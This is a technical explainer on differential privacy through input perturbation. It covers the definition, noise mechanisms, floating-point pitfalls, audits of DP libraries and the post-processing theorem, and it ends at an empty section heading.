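# Input perturbation for differential privacy: adding noise to records before they are released, and what that protects in training

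## What differential privacy promises, and the four places where noise can be added

Input perturbation protects personal data by adding random noise to each person's record before it leaves that person's device or the organisation that holds it. Recipients see only the noisy records, which are still useful for statistics and for training machine-learning models because the errors that hide one person tend to cancel out over thousands of people. How much noise is enough depends on the standard of protection, which is usually differential privacy (DP). A randomized procedure is differentially private if changing one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a small, stated amount.

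Removing names from records does not guarantee that the people in them stay anonymous. In the mid-1990s a Massachusetts agency released health data on state employees after deleting names, addresses and social security numbers. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, bought the voter register for the city of Cambridge for $20 and matched the two files on sex, zip code and date of birth. *Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) reports that six people in Cambridge shared Governor William Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his zip code. Sweeney sent the governor his medical records.

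Publishing only averages does not solve the problem either. Fioretto and colleagues imagine a company with 25 employees that announces an average salary of $500,000, hires a man named Rick, and updates the figure to $505,000. Neither average reveals Rick's salary by itself, but anyone can turn both back into totals and subtract to find that he earns $630,000.

Trained models also leak information about their training data. A model often gives more confident answers on its training examples than on new ones, and a membership inference attack uses that gap to guess whether a particular record was in the training set. Some models repeat their training data outright. In 2021 a chatbot from the South Korean company Scatter Lab reproduced private conversations from its training data, although the company had tried to remove personal details.

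### The definition

Call two datasets neighbouring if they have the same size and differ in one person's record. Let M be a randomized procedure that takes a dataset and produces an output, such as a table or a trained model. M satisfies ε-DP (epsilon-DP) if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Replacing one person's record with any other makes no outcome more than e^ε times as likely. With ε = 1 the factor is about 2.72, so an outcome that had a probability of 10% can rise to at most about 27%. The inequality also holds with the two datasets exchanged, so the probability cannot fall below about 3.7%. With ε = 0.1 the upper limit is about 11%. With ε = 5 it is above 99%, so the guarantee barely limits how likely that outcome can become.

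The same bound limits what an attacker can conclude. Suppose the attacker knows every record except one and thinks two values for that record are equally likely. After seeing the output of a procedure with ε = 1, the attacker can be at most 73% sure of either value. This holds whatever computing power or outside information the attacker has. The probabilities in the definition come only from the procedure's own random choices, so a procedure without randomness can satisfy it only if its output is the same for every dataset.

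A looser version, (ε, δ)-DP, adds a small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side of the inequality. This permits some kinds of noise that the strict version rules out, notably Gaussian noise. But a procedure that publishes each person's record in full with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing about that person, also satisfies the definition, with ε = 0. With a million people and δ = 0.001, it exposes about a thousand of them. For that reason, practitioners set δ far below one divided by the number of records.

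DP limits the extra harm that comes from a person's own data being in a study. It does not stop anyone from learning facts about people in general. If a study finds that smoking causes lung cancer, an insurer who knows that Rick smokes will think he is more likely to get the disease. DP does not prevent this, because the study would have reached the same finding without his record.

Published values of ε also depend on what "neighbouring" means. The replace-one meaning used here comes from *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006), which introduced the definition of differential privacy. The updated 2017 version counts two datasets as neighbours when one contains an extra person. A procedure that is ε-DP under that add-or-remove meaning is only guaranteed to be 2ε-DP under replace-one, because replacing a person means removing one and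 adding another. Replace-one suits input perturbation well when every device sends in one noisy record, because the number of participants is then no secret and only the contents of the records need hiding.

### Sensitivity, clipping and composition

Sensitivity is the largest change that replacing one record can make to the quantity being released. For a count of people with diabetes, it is 1. For a histogram, it is 2, because moving a person from one bin to another lowers one count and raises another. Fioretto and colleagues give the example of the average age of 10,000 people whose ages lie between 0 and 100. One record can change that average by at most 0.01 years, so a little noise hides any individual. With ε = 0.5, the published average is within about 0.06 years of the true average 95% of the time.

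That calculation relied on a maximum age. Many quantities have no natural maximum, so one extreme record could change the result without limit. Clipping imposes a maximum by shrinking any record or gradient that exceeds a fixed size. If the limit on salaries is $200,000, Rick's $630,000 enters the calculation as $200,000. A gradient is the list of numbers a training algorithm uses to adjust a model's parameters, and clipping scales an oversized gradient down but keeps its direction. Sensitivity is then known in advance, but the clipped data differ somewhat from the true data. Sedrakyan, Grosshans and Kashefi (2026), in *Private training in quantum machine learning*, describe the distortion from clipping gradients as a potentially major source of lost accuracy, separate from the noise.

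Composition is the rule that privacy losses add up when several releases draw on the same raw data. Dwork and colleagues give the example of two hospitals with overlapping patients, each publishing ε-DP statistics without consulting the other. A patient who attended both still has a guarantee of 2ε. The values of δ add up in the same way. Exact averages provide no such guarantee, as the example of Rick's salary showed. Over thousands of training steps, plain addition greatly overstates the loss, so people who train private models use tighter accounting methods.

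A guarantee that covers single records at ε is weaker for people who contributed more than one. If someone contributed five records, the guarantee for all five together is only 5ε.

### Who sees the raw record

In the central model of differential privacy, people give their raw records to a trusted holder, such as a national statistics office, which adds noise to whatever it publishes. In the local model, each person randomizes their record before anyone else sees it, so no trusted holder is needed.

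The local model needs far more noise than the central model for the same ε, so its results are much less accurate. If ages range from 0 to 100, a trusted holder who publishes the average age of 10,000 people has to hide a shift of only 0.01 years, the most one person can change the average. A person who adds noise to their own age before sending it has to hide the full 100-year range. The local model gives more protection against break-ins, because the collector's servers hold only noisy records, while a break-in at a central holder exposes everyone's original data.

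Encryption serves a different purpose from differential privacy. It can keep records hidden while several parties train a model together, but the finished model can still leak what it memorized (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026, *SoK*).

### From record to model: four places for noise

Suppose a group of hospitals wants a model that predicts which patients will be readmitted. The hospitals send patient records to a training team, which chooses an objective, the function that training will minimize. The objective is usually the model's average prediction error over all the records, and choosing parameters to minimize that average is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). An algorithm follows gradients to adjust the parameters step by step, producing a finished model. Noise can be added to the records, the objective, the gradients, or the finished model.

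Input perturbation adds noise to the records themselves, on a patient's phone or on a hospital's own server. The training team receives noisy records and can train on them as it would on any others. A theorem called post-processing extends the guarantee to everything computed from those records, provided nobody uses the original records again. But noise large enough to hide a patient can also hide the patterns the model is supposed to find. The guarantee also covers only the fields that receive noise, so if the hospitals add noise to every measurement but send the readmission label unchanged, the label has no protection.

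Objective perturbation adds a random term to the function being minimized and leaves the records unchanged. Its usual privacy proof assumes that the objective is strongly convex, which roughly means it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Neural network objectives generally are not.

Gradient perturbation adds noise during training. Its standard form is DP-SGD, a private version of stochastic gradient descent, the algorithm used to train most neural networks. At every step, DP-SGD clips each example's gradient and adds noise to the sum of the clipped gradients. Capano and colleagues judge gradient perturbation the most practical of the four options because it works with any model trained using gradients.

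Output perturbation trains the model normally and then adds noise to the finished parameters. Calibrating the noise requires knowing how much one record could have changed those parameters. This can be worked out for simple models such as linear regression, but in neural networks the relationship between data and parameters is too complex to analyse.

| Place for noise | Who sees raw records | What the guarantee covers |
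|---|---|---|
| Input | Only the person or organisation that adds the noise | The noisy records and everything computed from them |
| Objective | The training team | The released model |
| Gradient | The training team | The noisy updates and the released model |
| Output | The training team | The noisy copy of the model, but not the original |

So only input perturbation removes the need to trust the training team. If patients add the noise on their own phones, they don't have to trust a hospital either, and this is fully the local model. Patients still have to trust the hospital if it adds the noise for them, because their records are protected only after they leave the hospital.

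A developer can also train a model without protection and add noise to each of its predictions. Sedrakyan and colleagues consider this a poor fit for models open to the public. Each answer is a new release that depends on the raw data, so by composition the privacy loss grows with every question. Training the model with DP instead fixes the privacy loss before the first question.

### Where input noise came from

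Input noise predates the definition of differential privacy. Warner proposed a form of it in *Randomized Response* (1965) because people refuse to answer embarrassing survey questions or lie in reply. Each respondent gets a spinner that lands on "A" with a known probability p and on "B" otherwise. The respondent spins it out of the interviewer's sight and says only whether it points to the group they belong to. A "yes" does not prove which group a respondent belongs to. If a share π of the population is in group A, the expected share of "yes" answers is πp + (1 − π)(1 − p), so the interviewer can estimate π from the observed share.

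Warner also worked out how many more respondents the noise requires. With p = 0.75 and a population split evenly, a survey needs about 400 respondents to match the precision of 100 honest direct answers. In today's terms that spinner has an ε of about 1.1, because each answer is three times as likely from one group as from the other. The randomized survey can still be more accurate if some people would lie when asked directly. Warner considered a direct survey of 1,000 people in which 60% belong to group A and a tenth of those deny it. A spinner with p = 0.7 would cut the mean squared error to about 40% of the direct survey's if it persuaded everyone to answer truthfully.

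Agrawal and Srikant, in *Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* (2000), brought the idea to machine learning. In their scheme, users add random numbers to fields such as age and salary before sending them in. The collector, who knows the distribution of the noise, estimates the distribution of the original values, but not the individual values, and builds decision trees from that estimate. They tested this on 100,000 synthetic training records, with enough noise that a 95% confidence interval for any value was at least as wide as the field's entire range. The better of their methods stayed within 5 percentage points of the accuracy on clean data for three of the five classification tasks, and within 15 points for the other two.

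Their measure of privacy, the width of that interval, was flawed because it ignored what an attacker can learn from the distribution the method is designed to recover. Agrawal and Aggarwal gave a counterexample in *On the Design and Quantification of Privacy Preserving Data Mining Algorithms* (2001). Suppose every true value lies either between 0 and 1 or between 4 and 5, and the noise is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. The interval measure gives a privacy of 2, the width of the noise. But anyone who knows the distribution can tell that a noisy value below 2 came from the lower group, which narrows the true value to an interval of width 1. A noisy value of −0.5 narrows it to between 0 and 0.5.

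In 2003 Alexandre Evfimievski and colleagues proposed looking instead at the worst case, the largest change that a noisy record could make to an attacker's beliefs. In 2006 Dwork and colleagues extended that condition from noisy records to any release of data, calling it "indistinguishability"; the term "differential privacy" came slightly later. They also showed how to meet the condition by adding noise. The amount required depends only on the chosen ε and the sensitivity, whatever the data contain and however many records there are.

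## How much noise a single record needs

Sending in a noisy record is equivalent to answering the query "what is this person's record?" with noise added. The sensitivity of that query is the largest distance between any two possible records, which is 100 years for an age between 0 and 100. The noise therefore has to be about as wide as the whole range of possible values, and wider if ε is small.

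The right kind of noise depends on the data. Randomized response suits yes-or-no answers and other categorical values, Laplace noise suits single numbers, and Gaussian noise suits records that contain many numbers.

### Randomized response

Warner's spinner lands on the truth with a probability p that the survey designer picks. To reach a chosen ε, the designer sets

p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε),

and each person reports the true answer with probability p and the opposite answer otherwise. With ε = 1, about 73% of reports are true. With ε = 0.1 the figure is 52.5%, barely better than a coin toss.

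Dwork and colleagues prove privacy by comparing how probable a report is under each possible true answer. A report of "yes" has probability p if the true answer is yes, and 1 − p if it is no. Dividing p by 1 − p gives e^ε, the largest ratio that the definition allows, and the same goes for a report of "no". Everyone else's reports have the same probabilities whatever this person's true answer is, so they cancel out of the ratio.

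The raw reports give a distorted picture of the population, but the collector can correct it. Suppose p is 0.75, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.1, and the true answer is yes for 30% of people. Three quarters of those people report yes, which is 22.5% of the population. A quarter of the other 70% also report yes, which adds 17.5%. The collector therefore sees 40% yes. If nobody's true answer were yes, the collector would see 25%, and if everybody's were, 75%. The observed 40% lies three tenths of the way between those two figures, so the estimate is 30%:

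estimated share = (observed share − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1) = (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.50 = 0.30.

This estimate is right on average, whatever the true share is. But dividing by 2p − 1 magnifies the random error in the observed share. It doubles the error at p = 0.75 and multiplies it by about 20 at ε = 0.1. In a small survey, the estimate can be negative.

Questions with more than two answers need more randomness. With k possible answers, a person reports the truth with probability e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1) and each of the other answers with probability 1 / (e^ε + k − 1), so the ratio between the two probabilities is again e^ε. At the ε that makes 75% of yes-or-no reports true, only 25% of reports are true for a question with ten possible answers.

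### Laplace noise

The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall off exponentially on both sides. The probability density of a noise value y is

(1 / 2b) × e^(−|y|/b),

where b is the scale of the noise. The standard deviation is about 1.4 times b. To release a number with ε-DP, set b to the sensitivity divided by ε.

To see why this works, suppose the noisy age is 120. It could have come from a person of 40 with noise of +80, or from a person of 70 with noise of +50. The two amounts of noise differ by 30, the gap between the true ages. For any output, the two amounts differ in size by at most that gap, which is at most the sensitivity. The output's densities under the two ages therefore differ by a factor of at most e^(sensitivity/b), which equals e^ε. Since this holds for every output, it also holds for every set of outputs.

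For ages between 0 and 100 and ε = 1, the noise has a scale of 100 years and a standard deviation of 141 years. It exceeds 100 years in either direction 37% of the time, so a noisy age of −85 or 230 is not unusual. Cutting such values back to the range from 0 to 100 would pull the average towards 50. A collector who wants averages should keep the out-of-range values, because the errors cancel on average if the values are left unchanged.

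If a record contains several numbers, the sensitivity for Laplace noise is the sum of the changes in all of them, known as the L1 sensitivity. A record with 14 numbers between 0 and 1 has an L1 sensitivity of 14, so each number needs noise of scale 14/ε. This is the same as releasing each number separately with a fourteenth of ε.

### Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise follows the bell curve. *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (Nichani, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes adding it independently to every number in a record as a standard approach to input perturbation. Its advantage is that the amount of noise needed depends on the L2 sensitivity, the largest straight-line distance between two records. For 14 numbers between 0 and 1, that distance is √14, or about 3.7, much less than 14. The drawback is that Gaussian noise requires a δ above zero.

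The classical formula for the standard deviation σ is

σ = Δ × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

where Δ is the L2 sensitivity. Take a record with 14 features, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and other measurements, each rescaled to a comparable size. The length of the record is the square root of the sum of the squared features, and clipping shrinks any record longer than 1 to length 1. Two clipped records can point in opposite directions, so the distance between them can be as much as 2. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10^−5, the square root in the formula is about 4.84, and σ = 2 × 4.84 / 0.5, or about 19.4.

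So every feature receives noise with a standard deviation of 19.4, although no feature can be larger than 1. The 14 noise values form a vector with a length of about √14 × 19.4, or 73, while the record they are added to has a length of at most 1.

The proof uses the privacy loss, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability density of the output given the true record and its density given some other record. For Laplace noise the loss never exceeds ε. For Gaussian noise it has no upper limit, because it grows as the noise moves the output further from the other record. But large losses are rare. In the example, the loss exceeds 0.5 only if the noise in that direction is greater than about 93, or 4.8 standard deviations. The probability of that is less than one in a million, which δ allows for.

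In fact δ covers it more than ten times over, so the classical formula adds more noise than necessary here. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, derived the exact condition. Gaussian noise provides (ε, δ)-DP if and only if

Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε × Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. No simple formula gives σ directly, but a computer can find the smallest value that satisfies the condition by repeated halving. In the example it is about 14.1, which shortens the noise vector from 73 to 53.

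For large ε, the classical formula can give too little noise. Its theorem covers only ε below 1, and the formula halves the noise every time ε doubles. Balle and Wang proved that, for any δ used in practice, σ must be at least Δ/√(2ε), and doubling ε lowers that minimum by only about 30%. With δ = 10^−5, the classical formula happens to give enough noise at ε = 8, but at ε = 16 the true δ, calculated from the exact condition, is about 34 times the stated one.

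### Why more features mean more noise

Suppose every feature lies between 0 and 1, ε is 0.5, and δ for the Gaussian noise is 10^−5. The noise on each feature then has the following standard deviations, with the Gaussian figures calculated from the exact condition.

| Number of features | Laplace noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 7.0 |
| 14 | 40 | 26 |
| 100 | 283 | 70 |

Laplace noise grows in proportion to the number of features, while Gaussian noise grows in proportion to the square root of that number. At these settings, Gaussian noise is smaller for records with seven or more features.

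Clipping records to a fixed length keeps the sensitivity at 2 and the noise on each feature at 14.1 however many features there are, but the features shrink as their number grows. If 14 features are equally large, each is about 0.27 after clipping. With 1,400 features, each is about 0.027, with the same amount of noise.

Each feature adds a direction in which two people's records can differ, and the noise has to hide the largest possible difference in every direction. Dropping features that are unlikely to help the model therefore reduces the noise needed on the rest, provided that the choice is based on public knowledge and not on the private records. Averaging over many people also reduces the error, but requires many more records.

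### When the sensitivity is wrong

These formulas protect people only if the sensitivity is correct, and the easiest way to get it wrong is to calculate the range from the data. For example, a hospital might add noise to the length of each patient's stay, when one patient stayed for 400 days and nobody else for more than 60. If the hospital takes the range from its own records, that patient makes the noise on everyone's record almost seven times as large. Anyone who receives the noisy records can then infer from how widely they scatter that a very long stay is among them, even if the hospital adds more noise to that patient's own record.

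Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, found this mistake in dpmm, an open-source library for generating private synthetic data. Unless the user specified the possible values of each column, the library used the largest value in the private data as the upper limit. They found a similar problem with categories in diffprivlib, IBM's differential privacy library. Its logistic regression code builds the list of possible labels from the data, so a rare diagnosis appears on the list only if someone in the data has it. The remedy is to fix ranges and categories in advance from public knowledge and clip whatever falls outside, or to use part of ε to estimate them privately.

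Repeated reports also weaken the protection. Suppose a phone reports its owner's age every day, with fresh Laplace noise of scale 100 each time. One report reveals little. After a year, the average of the 365 reports has a standard deviation of only about 7 years, and the daily ε of 1 adds up to 365 by composition. Sending the same noisy value every day would prevent the averaging, but that works only for facts that don't change. Apple's system also faces this problem because it collects data from the same devices daily.

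People who contribute several records create the same difficulty within a single release. To keep a patient's five hospital visits within a total of ε, the hospital has to make the Laplace noise on each visit five times as large. Gaussian noise needs to be only √5, or about 2.2, times as large, because it depends on the straight-line distance between two sets of records, which grows with the square root of the number of records. Either way, someone has to set a maximum number of records per person. When Balle and Wang released noisy maps of New York taxi journeys, they wanted to hide whole taxis instead of single trips, so they assumed that no driver made more than five trips in an hour and set the sensitivity to 5. A data holder can enforce such a limit by discarding the surplus trips.

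### Noise with gaps in it

The proofs assume that noise can take any real value, but computers store numbers with limited precision. *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) showed that this difference can destroy the privacy guarantee even when the formula for the noise is correct.

The usual way to generate Laplace noise is to take the logarithm of a random number between 0 and 1. After rounding, some noise values come up repeatedly and others never do. Adding this noise to a true value of 0 therefore gives a different set of possible outputs than adding it to a true value of 1. An output that belongs to only one of the sets reveals the true value. Mironov compares this to noise that is always an even number. However large the noise is, an odd result means that the true count was odd.

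In Mironov's tests with a true value of 0 or 1 and noise scales up to 3, a single output revealed the true value at least 35% of the time, and almost always when the scale was small. Even at a scale of one million, where ε should be one millionth, a single output ruled out one of two neighbouring datasets almost 40% of the time. All four general-purpose DP systems then available to the public had the flaw. Mironov attacked one of them, PINQ, and reconstructed a database of 18,000 records with fewer than 1,000 queries, whose total ε was less than one millionth by PINQ's own accounting.

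Rounding the result after adding the noise solves the problem. In Mironov's "snapping mechanism", the program clips the true value, adds the noise, rounds the result to a coarse grid and clips it again. The grid spacing is the smallest power of two at least as large as the noise scale, so the rounding adds an error no larger than that scale. Rounding the noise before adding it does not work, because if the noise is always a multiple of some small step, two true values that differ by half a step have no possible outputs in common. Programs that use only whole numbers or fixed-point numbers don't have the problem, which makes them a sensible choice for a phone that reports ages or counts.

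Gaussian noise has the same weakness. In *Are We There Yet?*, Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021) carried out a similar attack on it, including against neural networks trained with DP. According to slides from a 2023 USENIX conference, OpenDP had been fixed, but diffprivlib had a fix only for Laplace noise, the snapping mechanism.

Limited precision can also make the sensitivity of a sum larger than it looks. Mironov constructed a list of about a billion numbers in which raising one number by 1 changes the computed total by 129, because rounding errors accumulate. Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues (2022) concluded that essentially all DP libraries added too little noise for this reason. Input perturbation avoids this flaw because each phone adds noise to its own record before any records are summed. The noise itself still has gaps, though, and every noisy field a phone sends is another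 output that can be examined for them.

### What audits of real code found

An audit tests whether a program satisfies the ε its developers state. The auditor runs the program many times on two neighbouring datasets and tries to tell from the outputs which dataset produced them. Under (ε, δ)-DP, the rate of correct detections can be at most e^ε times the rate of false alarms, plus δ. If the auditor exceeds that bound, the stated ε is wrong. If the auditor stays within it, the stated ε could still be wrong, since a better attack might exceed the bound.

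In an early case, *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) examined a new training method whose developers reported 98.9% accuracy at recognizing handwritten digits with an ε of only 0.21. The auditors trained 100,000 models on the standard dataset and another 100,000 on the same dataset plus one mislabelled image. Their test, based on how well each model fitted that image, flagged 4,922 of the models trained with it and 174 of the others. Allowing for chance, the true ε had to be above 2.79, more than ten times the stated value.

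The cause was a sensitivity error. The code averaged images over each batch of 4,096 before clipping, but divided the sensitivity by the batch size as if it averaged after clipping. The noise was therefore 4,096 times too small. The developers accepted the finding and began fixing the code. The auditors trained more models than they needed. Training 1,000 would have been enough to reject the stated ε with 99% confidence, and would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor.

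In *SnapAudit*, Xia, Liu and Xiong (2026) reduced the computation needed to audit systems that put private examples into a language model's prompt. One such system divides the examples into groups, asks the model the same question with each group, adds Gaussian noise to the vote counts and reports the winner. Running the model is slow, but its answers hardly vary when the prompt stays the same and random sampling is off. The researchers therefore recorded the votes from 20,000 model runs, with and without a target example, and then simulated a million rounds of noise on them.

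The system calculated its noise with the classical Gaussian formula. At a stated ε of 16, the auditors measured a privacy loss of 17.34 on a set of questions and 17.30 on a set of news articles, so the guarantee was false. At a stated ε of 8, they measured about 7.9, which is within the limit. When they replaced the classical formula with Balle and Wang's exact condition, the same kind of attack at ε = 16 measured a loss of about 15.1, also within the limit.

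Xia and colleagues found another error in a system that averages embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Each embedding has length 1, and the system's designers assumed a sensitivity of 1. That is enough when the system averages two or more embeddings, but the sensitivity of a single embedding is 2, as in the example with 14 features. On a set of conversation summaries, the measured privacy loss was about 25 at a stated ε of 16. Anyone who adds noise to individual records of length 1 can make the same mistake.

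They also planted a bug to see whether their method would catch it. The bug passed the variance of the noise, σ², to a function that expects the standard deviation, σ. At ε = 8 the correct σ was 0.85, but the program used 0.72, and the measured loss rose to about 9.6. Squaring a number below 1 makes it smaller, so this bug weakens privacy only when σ is below 1. In the example with 14 features, it would raise σ from 19.4 to about 376, making the records very private but almost useless.

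The largest of these audits, published by Cebere and colleagues in February 2026, covered 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. Their method needs far fewer runs because it compares what happens inside the program. They run the code on one small dataset and record the output of every function that adds noise. Then they run it on a neighbouring dataset with the same random numbers and force those functions to return the recorded outputs. Everything the program does with these outputs should be identical in both runs, so any difference means that private data have bypassed the noise. The auditors also compare the inputs to each noise function across the two runs. If the inputs differ by more than the stated sensitivity, the noise is too small.

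Most of the bugs were simple slips in code around the noise functions:

| Library | Error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | Clips the data, then computes a statistic from the unclipped version | One extreme record can exceed the stated sensitivity without limit |
| Synthcity | Noise formula can give a scale of zero | The program releases the true value |
| MOSTLY AI | Makes two noisy releases from the same column and counts one | The true loss is 2ε where the system reports ε |
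| diffprivlib | Uses only the lower end of a feature's range to set the sensitivity | The noise can be too small, or absent |

Cebere and colleagues also tested how libraries handle infinite values and "NaN", a code for a missing or undefined number. Checking whether NaN is larger than a limit returns "false", so clipping code often leaves it unchanged. NaN plus any amount of noise is still NaN, so a phone that added noise to its records after such clipping would reveal exactly which fields were missing. Of the libraries they tested, only Google's handled infinite values and NaN correctly every time.

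The auditors found no violations in several other tools, including TensorFlow Privacy, JAX Privacy and the parts of OpenDP that they examined. Those tools could still have bugs, because the method can catch a bug only if the test data trigger it. The count of 13 is probably too low, since the auditors stopped at the first bug they found in each algorithm.

Code for input perturbation is relatively easy to audit because the noise function takes one record and returns one noisy record. A tester can run it millions of times on the same two inputs without training a model. In *Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols*, Arcolezi (2023) built an auditing tool, LDP-Auditor, and applied it to many methods for randomizing records at the source, including methods for repeated reports and for records with several fields. The audits revealed a bug in an established Python package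 for local differential privacy.

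## Why everything computed from the noisy release stays private

After a hospital releases its records with noise added, other people will clean them, plot them and train models on them. None of this weakens the privacy guarantee as long as nobody goes back to the original records. This follows from the post-processing theorem. Let M be an (ε, δ)-DP procedure, and let f be any function whose only input is the output of M. Then running M on a dataset and applying f to the result is also (ε, δ)-DP.

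In input perturbation, M is the step in which everyone adds noise, and its output is the whole table of noisy records. If each person contributes one row, a table of any size has the same ε as a single row. Each row's noise is independent, so replacing one person's record changes only that row's probabilities.

### The proof

Suppose first that f involves no randomness. Marco Gaboardi, in the course slides *Differential Privacy: Basic properties*, proves this case for δ = 0, and the same steps work for any δ. Take two neighbouring datasets D and D′ and any set S of final results. Let T be the set of all noisy tables that f turns into a result in S. The final result is in S exactly when the noisy table is in T, so the two events have the same probability. The DP inequality holds for every set of tables that M could produce, including T. Therefore

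Pr[f(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ = e^ε × Pr[f(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ.

For example, adding Laplace noise of scale 100 to an age between 0 and 100 gives ε = 1. If f reports only whether the noisy age is above 50, then T is the set of all noisy ages above 50. The answer is "yes" about 30% of the time for a newborn and 70% of the time for a 100-year-old, a ratio of about 2.3, which is below the limit of 2.72. Reducing the age to a yes or no lowered the largest possible privacy loss from 1 to about 0.83. Processing can lower the loss, but it cannot raise it above ε.

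Most training does involve randomness, because the algorithm picks random starting parameters and shuffles the records. To cover this, imagine drawing all of those random choices in advance and calling them c. Once c is fixed, f is an ordinary function with its own set of tables, T_c, and the inequality above applies. Averaging over all possible values of c gives

Σ Pr[c] × Pr[M(D) ∈ T_c] ≤ Σ Pr[c] × (e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ T_c] + δ).

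The left side is the probability that the final result is in S when the data are D. The right side is e^ε times the same probability for D′, plus δ, because the probabilities of all values of c add up to 1. So ε and δ are again unchanged.

The averaging works only if c has the same distribution for both datasets and does not depend on M's noise. *An Axiomatic View of Statistical Privacy and Utility* (Kifer and Lin, 2012) includes both conditions in its statement of the property.

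The proof holds regardless of computing power or outside information, so f can be an attack as well as an analysis. An encrypted table, by contrast, is safe only until someone obtains the key or breaks the cipher. Kifer and Lin point out that decryption is a form of post-processing. Any privacy definition that is preserved under post-processing and allows publishing encrypted data must therefore also allow publishing the raw data. They suggest that an organisation that can tolerate some loss of information could store only the noisy data, so it would have no keys to protect.

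### Any number of models for one ε

Suppose the training team fills in missing values, drops some features, and tries both a linear model and a neural network. It trains each for 100 passes over the data, compares 50 settings and publishes the best result. All of these steps use only the noisy table, so the published model has the same ε as the table. The team could also publish all 50 models and the code, or come back a year later with a new question, without increasing ε. It can also correct its estimates for the known distribution of the noise, just as a statistics office can adjust noisy census tables until the subtotals match the totals.

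Methods that return to the raw data add to the total privacy loss, ε, each time. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares the total ε to a sum of money that a system designer divides among analyses. Giving one analysis a larger share makes it more accurate but leaves less for the rest. If a team trains 50 models with DP-SGD at ε = 1 each, plain addition puts the total at 50. Publishing only the best model does not reduce the total to 1, because the choice depended on all 50. Tighter accounting lowers the total, but each extra run on the raw data still adds to it.

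DP-SGD also relies on post-processing within each step. Once the algorithm has added noise to a gradient, it can apply momentum or a learning-rate schedule without further privacy loss, as Sedrakyan and colleagues note. But the next step computes new gradients from the raw records, which counts as another release.

*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2013) describes a general law that overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy. Training a million models on one noisy table does not break this law, because all of them are trained on the same errors. If a patient's blood pressure is recorded as 19 units too high in the noisy table, every model is trained on that value, so comparing the models cannot reveal the true one. To be able to train any number of models, the team has to add much more noise to each record before releasing the table.

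### Checking models against the raw records

A common way to lose the guarantee is to train models on noisy records and then test them on raw ones to decide which model the hospital publishes. That choice depends on the raw data, so the theorem no longer applies, even though the raw records were never used in training.

Suppose an attacker knows every patient's true record except for one patient's readmission label. Two models trained on the noisy records are right about the same number of the other patients. Model A predicts that the remaining patient was readmitted, and model B predicts the opposite. If the hospital publishes whichever model scores higher on the raw records, publishing A reveals with certainty that the patient was readmitted, so no finite ε describes the release. Publishing a model's exact accuracy on the raw records has the same flaw, because the attacker can count its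 correct predictions for the other patients and subtract them from the total.

The team can avoid the problem by testing on noisy records or public data. It can also test on raw records and add noise to the scores, but this adds some privacy loss. With 1,000 test patients, one record changes a model's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. If the team scores 200 models with a total ε of 1, each score gets an ε of 0.005 and needs Laplace noise with a scale of 20 percentage points, which makes the scores useless. If it first uses the noisy records to pick the best five models, which adds no privacy loss, each score needs noise with a scale of only 0.5 percentage points.

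Räisä, Koskela and Honkela (2025), in *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity*, built this kind of check into a search for the smallest workable ε. They released noisy statistics from a census dataset and generated synthetic records from them. They then trained a classifier on the synthetic records and tested it on real ones that they had set aside. If the accuracy was below a chosen threshold, they released the statistics again with less noise. They allowed up to seven attempts, with ε rising from 0.01 to 1. (Their ε belongs to Rényi DP, a variant of the definition, so its values are not directly comparable with those used elsewhere.)

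The tests had a separate ε of 0.01, but this did not increase the total because the training and test records came from different people. Each person's record was used either for the released statistics or for the tests, so the overall ε is the larger of the two values. Because of the noise, the tests sometimes passed a classifier that was below the threshold or failed one that was above it. Setting aside fewer records for testing could improve the final accuracy by leaving more for training, but it led to a higher final ε.

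Data cleaning can also bring the raw data back in. If an analyst checks an implausible noisy value against the original for a typing error, the corrected table is no longer computed from the noisy one alone. The same is true if someone joins the noisy records to a billing table that contains the same patients' true ages.

### Releasing a second noisy copy

Suppose the training team complains that the data are too noisy, and the hospital sends a second copy with fresh noise. The theorem covers anything computed from the two copies together, but the combined ε is higher than the ε of either copy alone, because the hospital used the raw records twice.

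For the records with 14 features clipped to length 1, an ε of 0.5 with δ = 10^−5 required Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 14.1 on each feature. Anyone with two independently noised copies can average the matching rows, which reduces the standard deviation to about 10. Adding the privacy parameters of the two copies gives ε = 1 with δ = 2 × 10^−5. Balle and Wang's exact condition, applied to the average, gives an ε of about 0.73 with δ still at 10^−5. For Gaussian noise, this lower ε is the true value for both copies together, because the average contains everything the pair reveals about the original records.

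A hospital can use this fact to improve a release in stages. In the method that Räisä and colleagues use, each new release combines all the earlier ones with one fresh noisy copy, giving more weight to the less noisy copies. The total privacy loss is then the same as if the hospital had sent out only the latest and most accurate release. But once it has sent out a copy with little noise, sending a noisier one later does not restore any protection.

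### Noisy features beside raw labels

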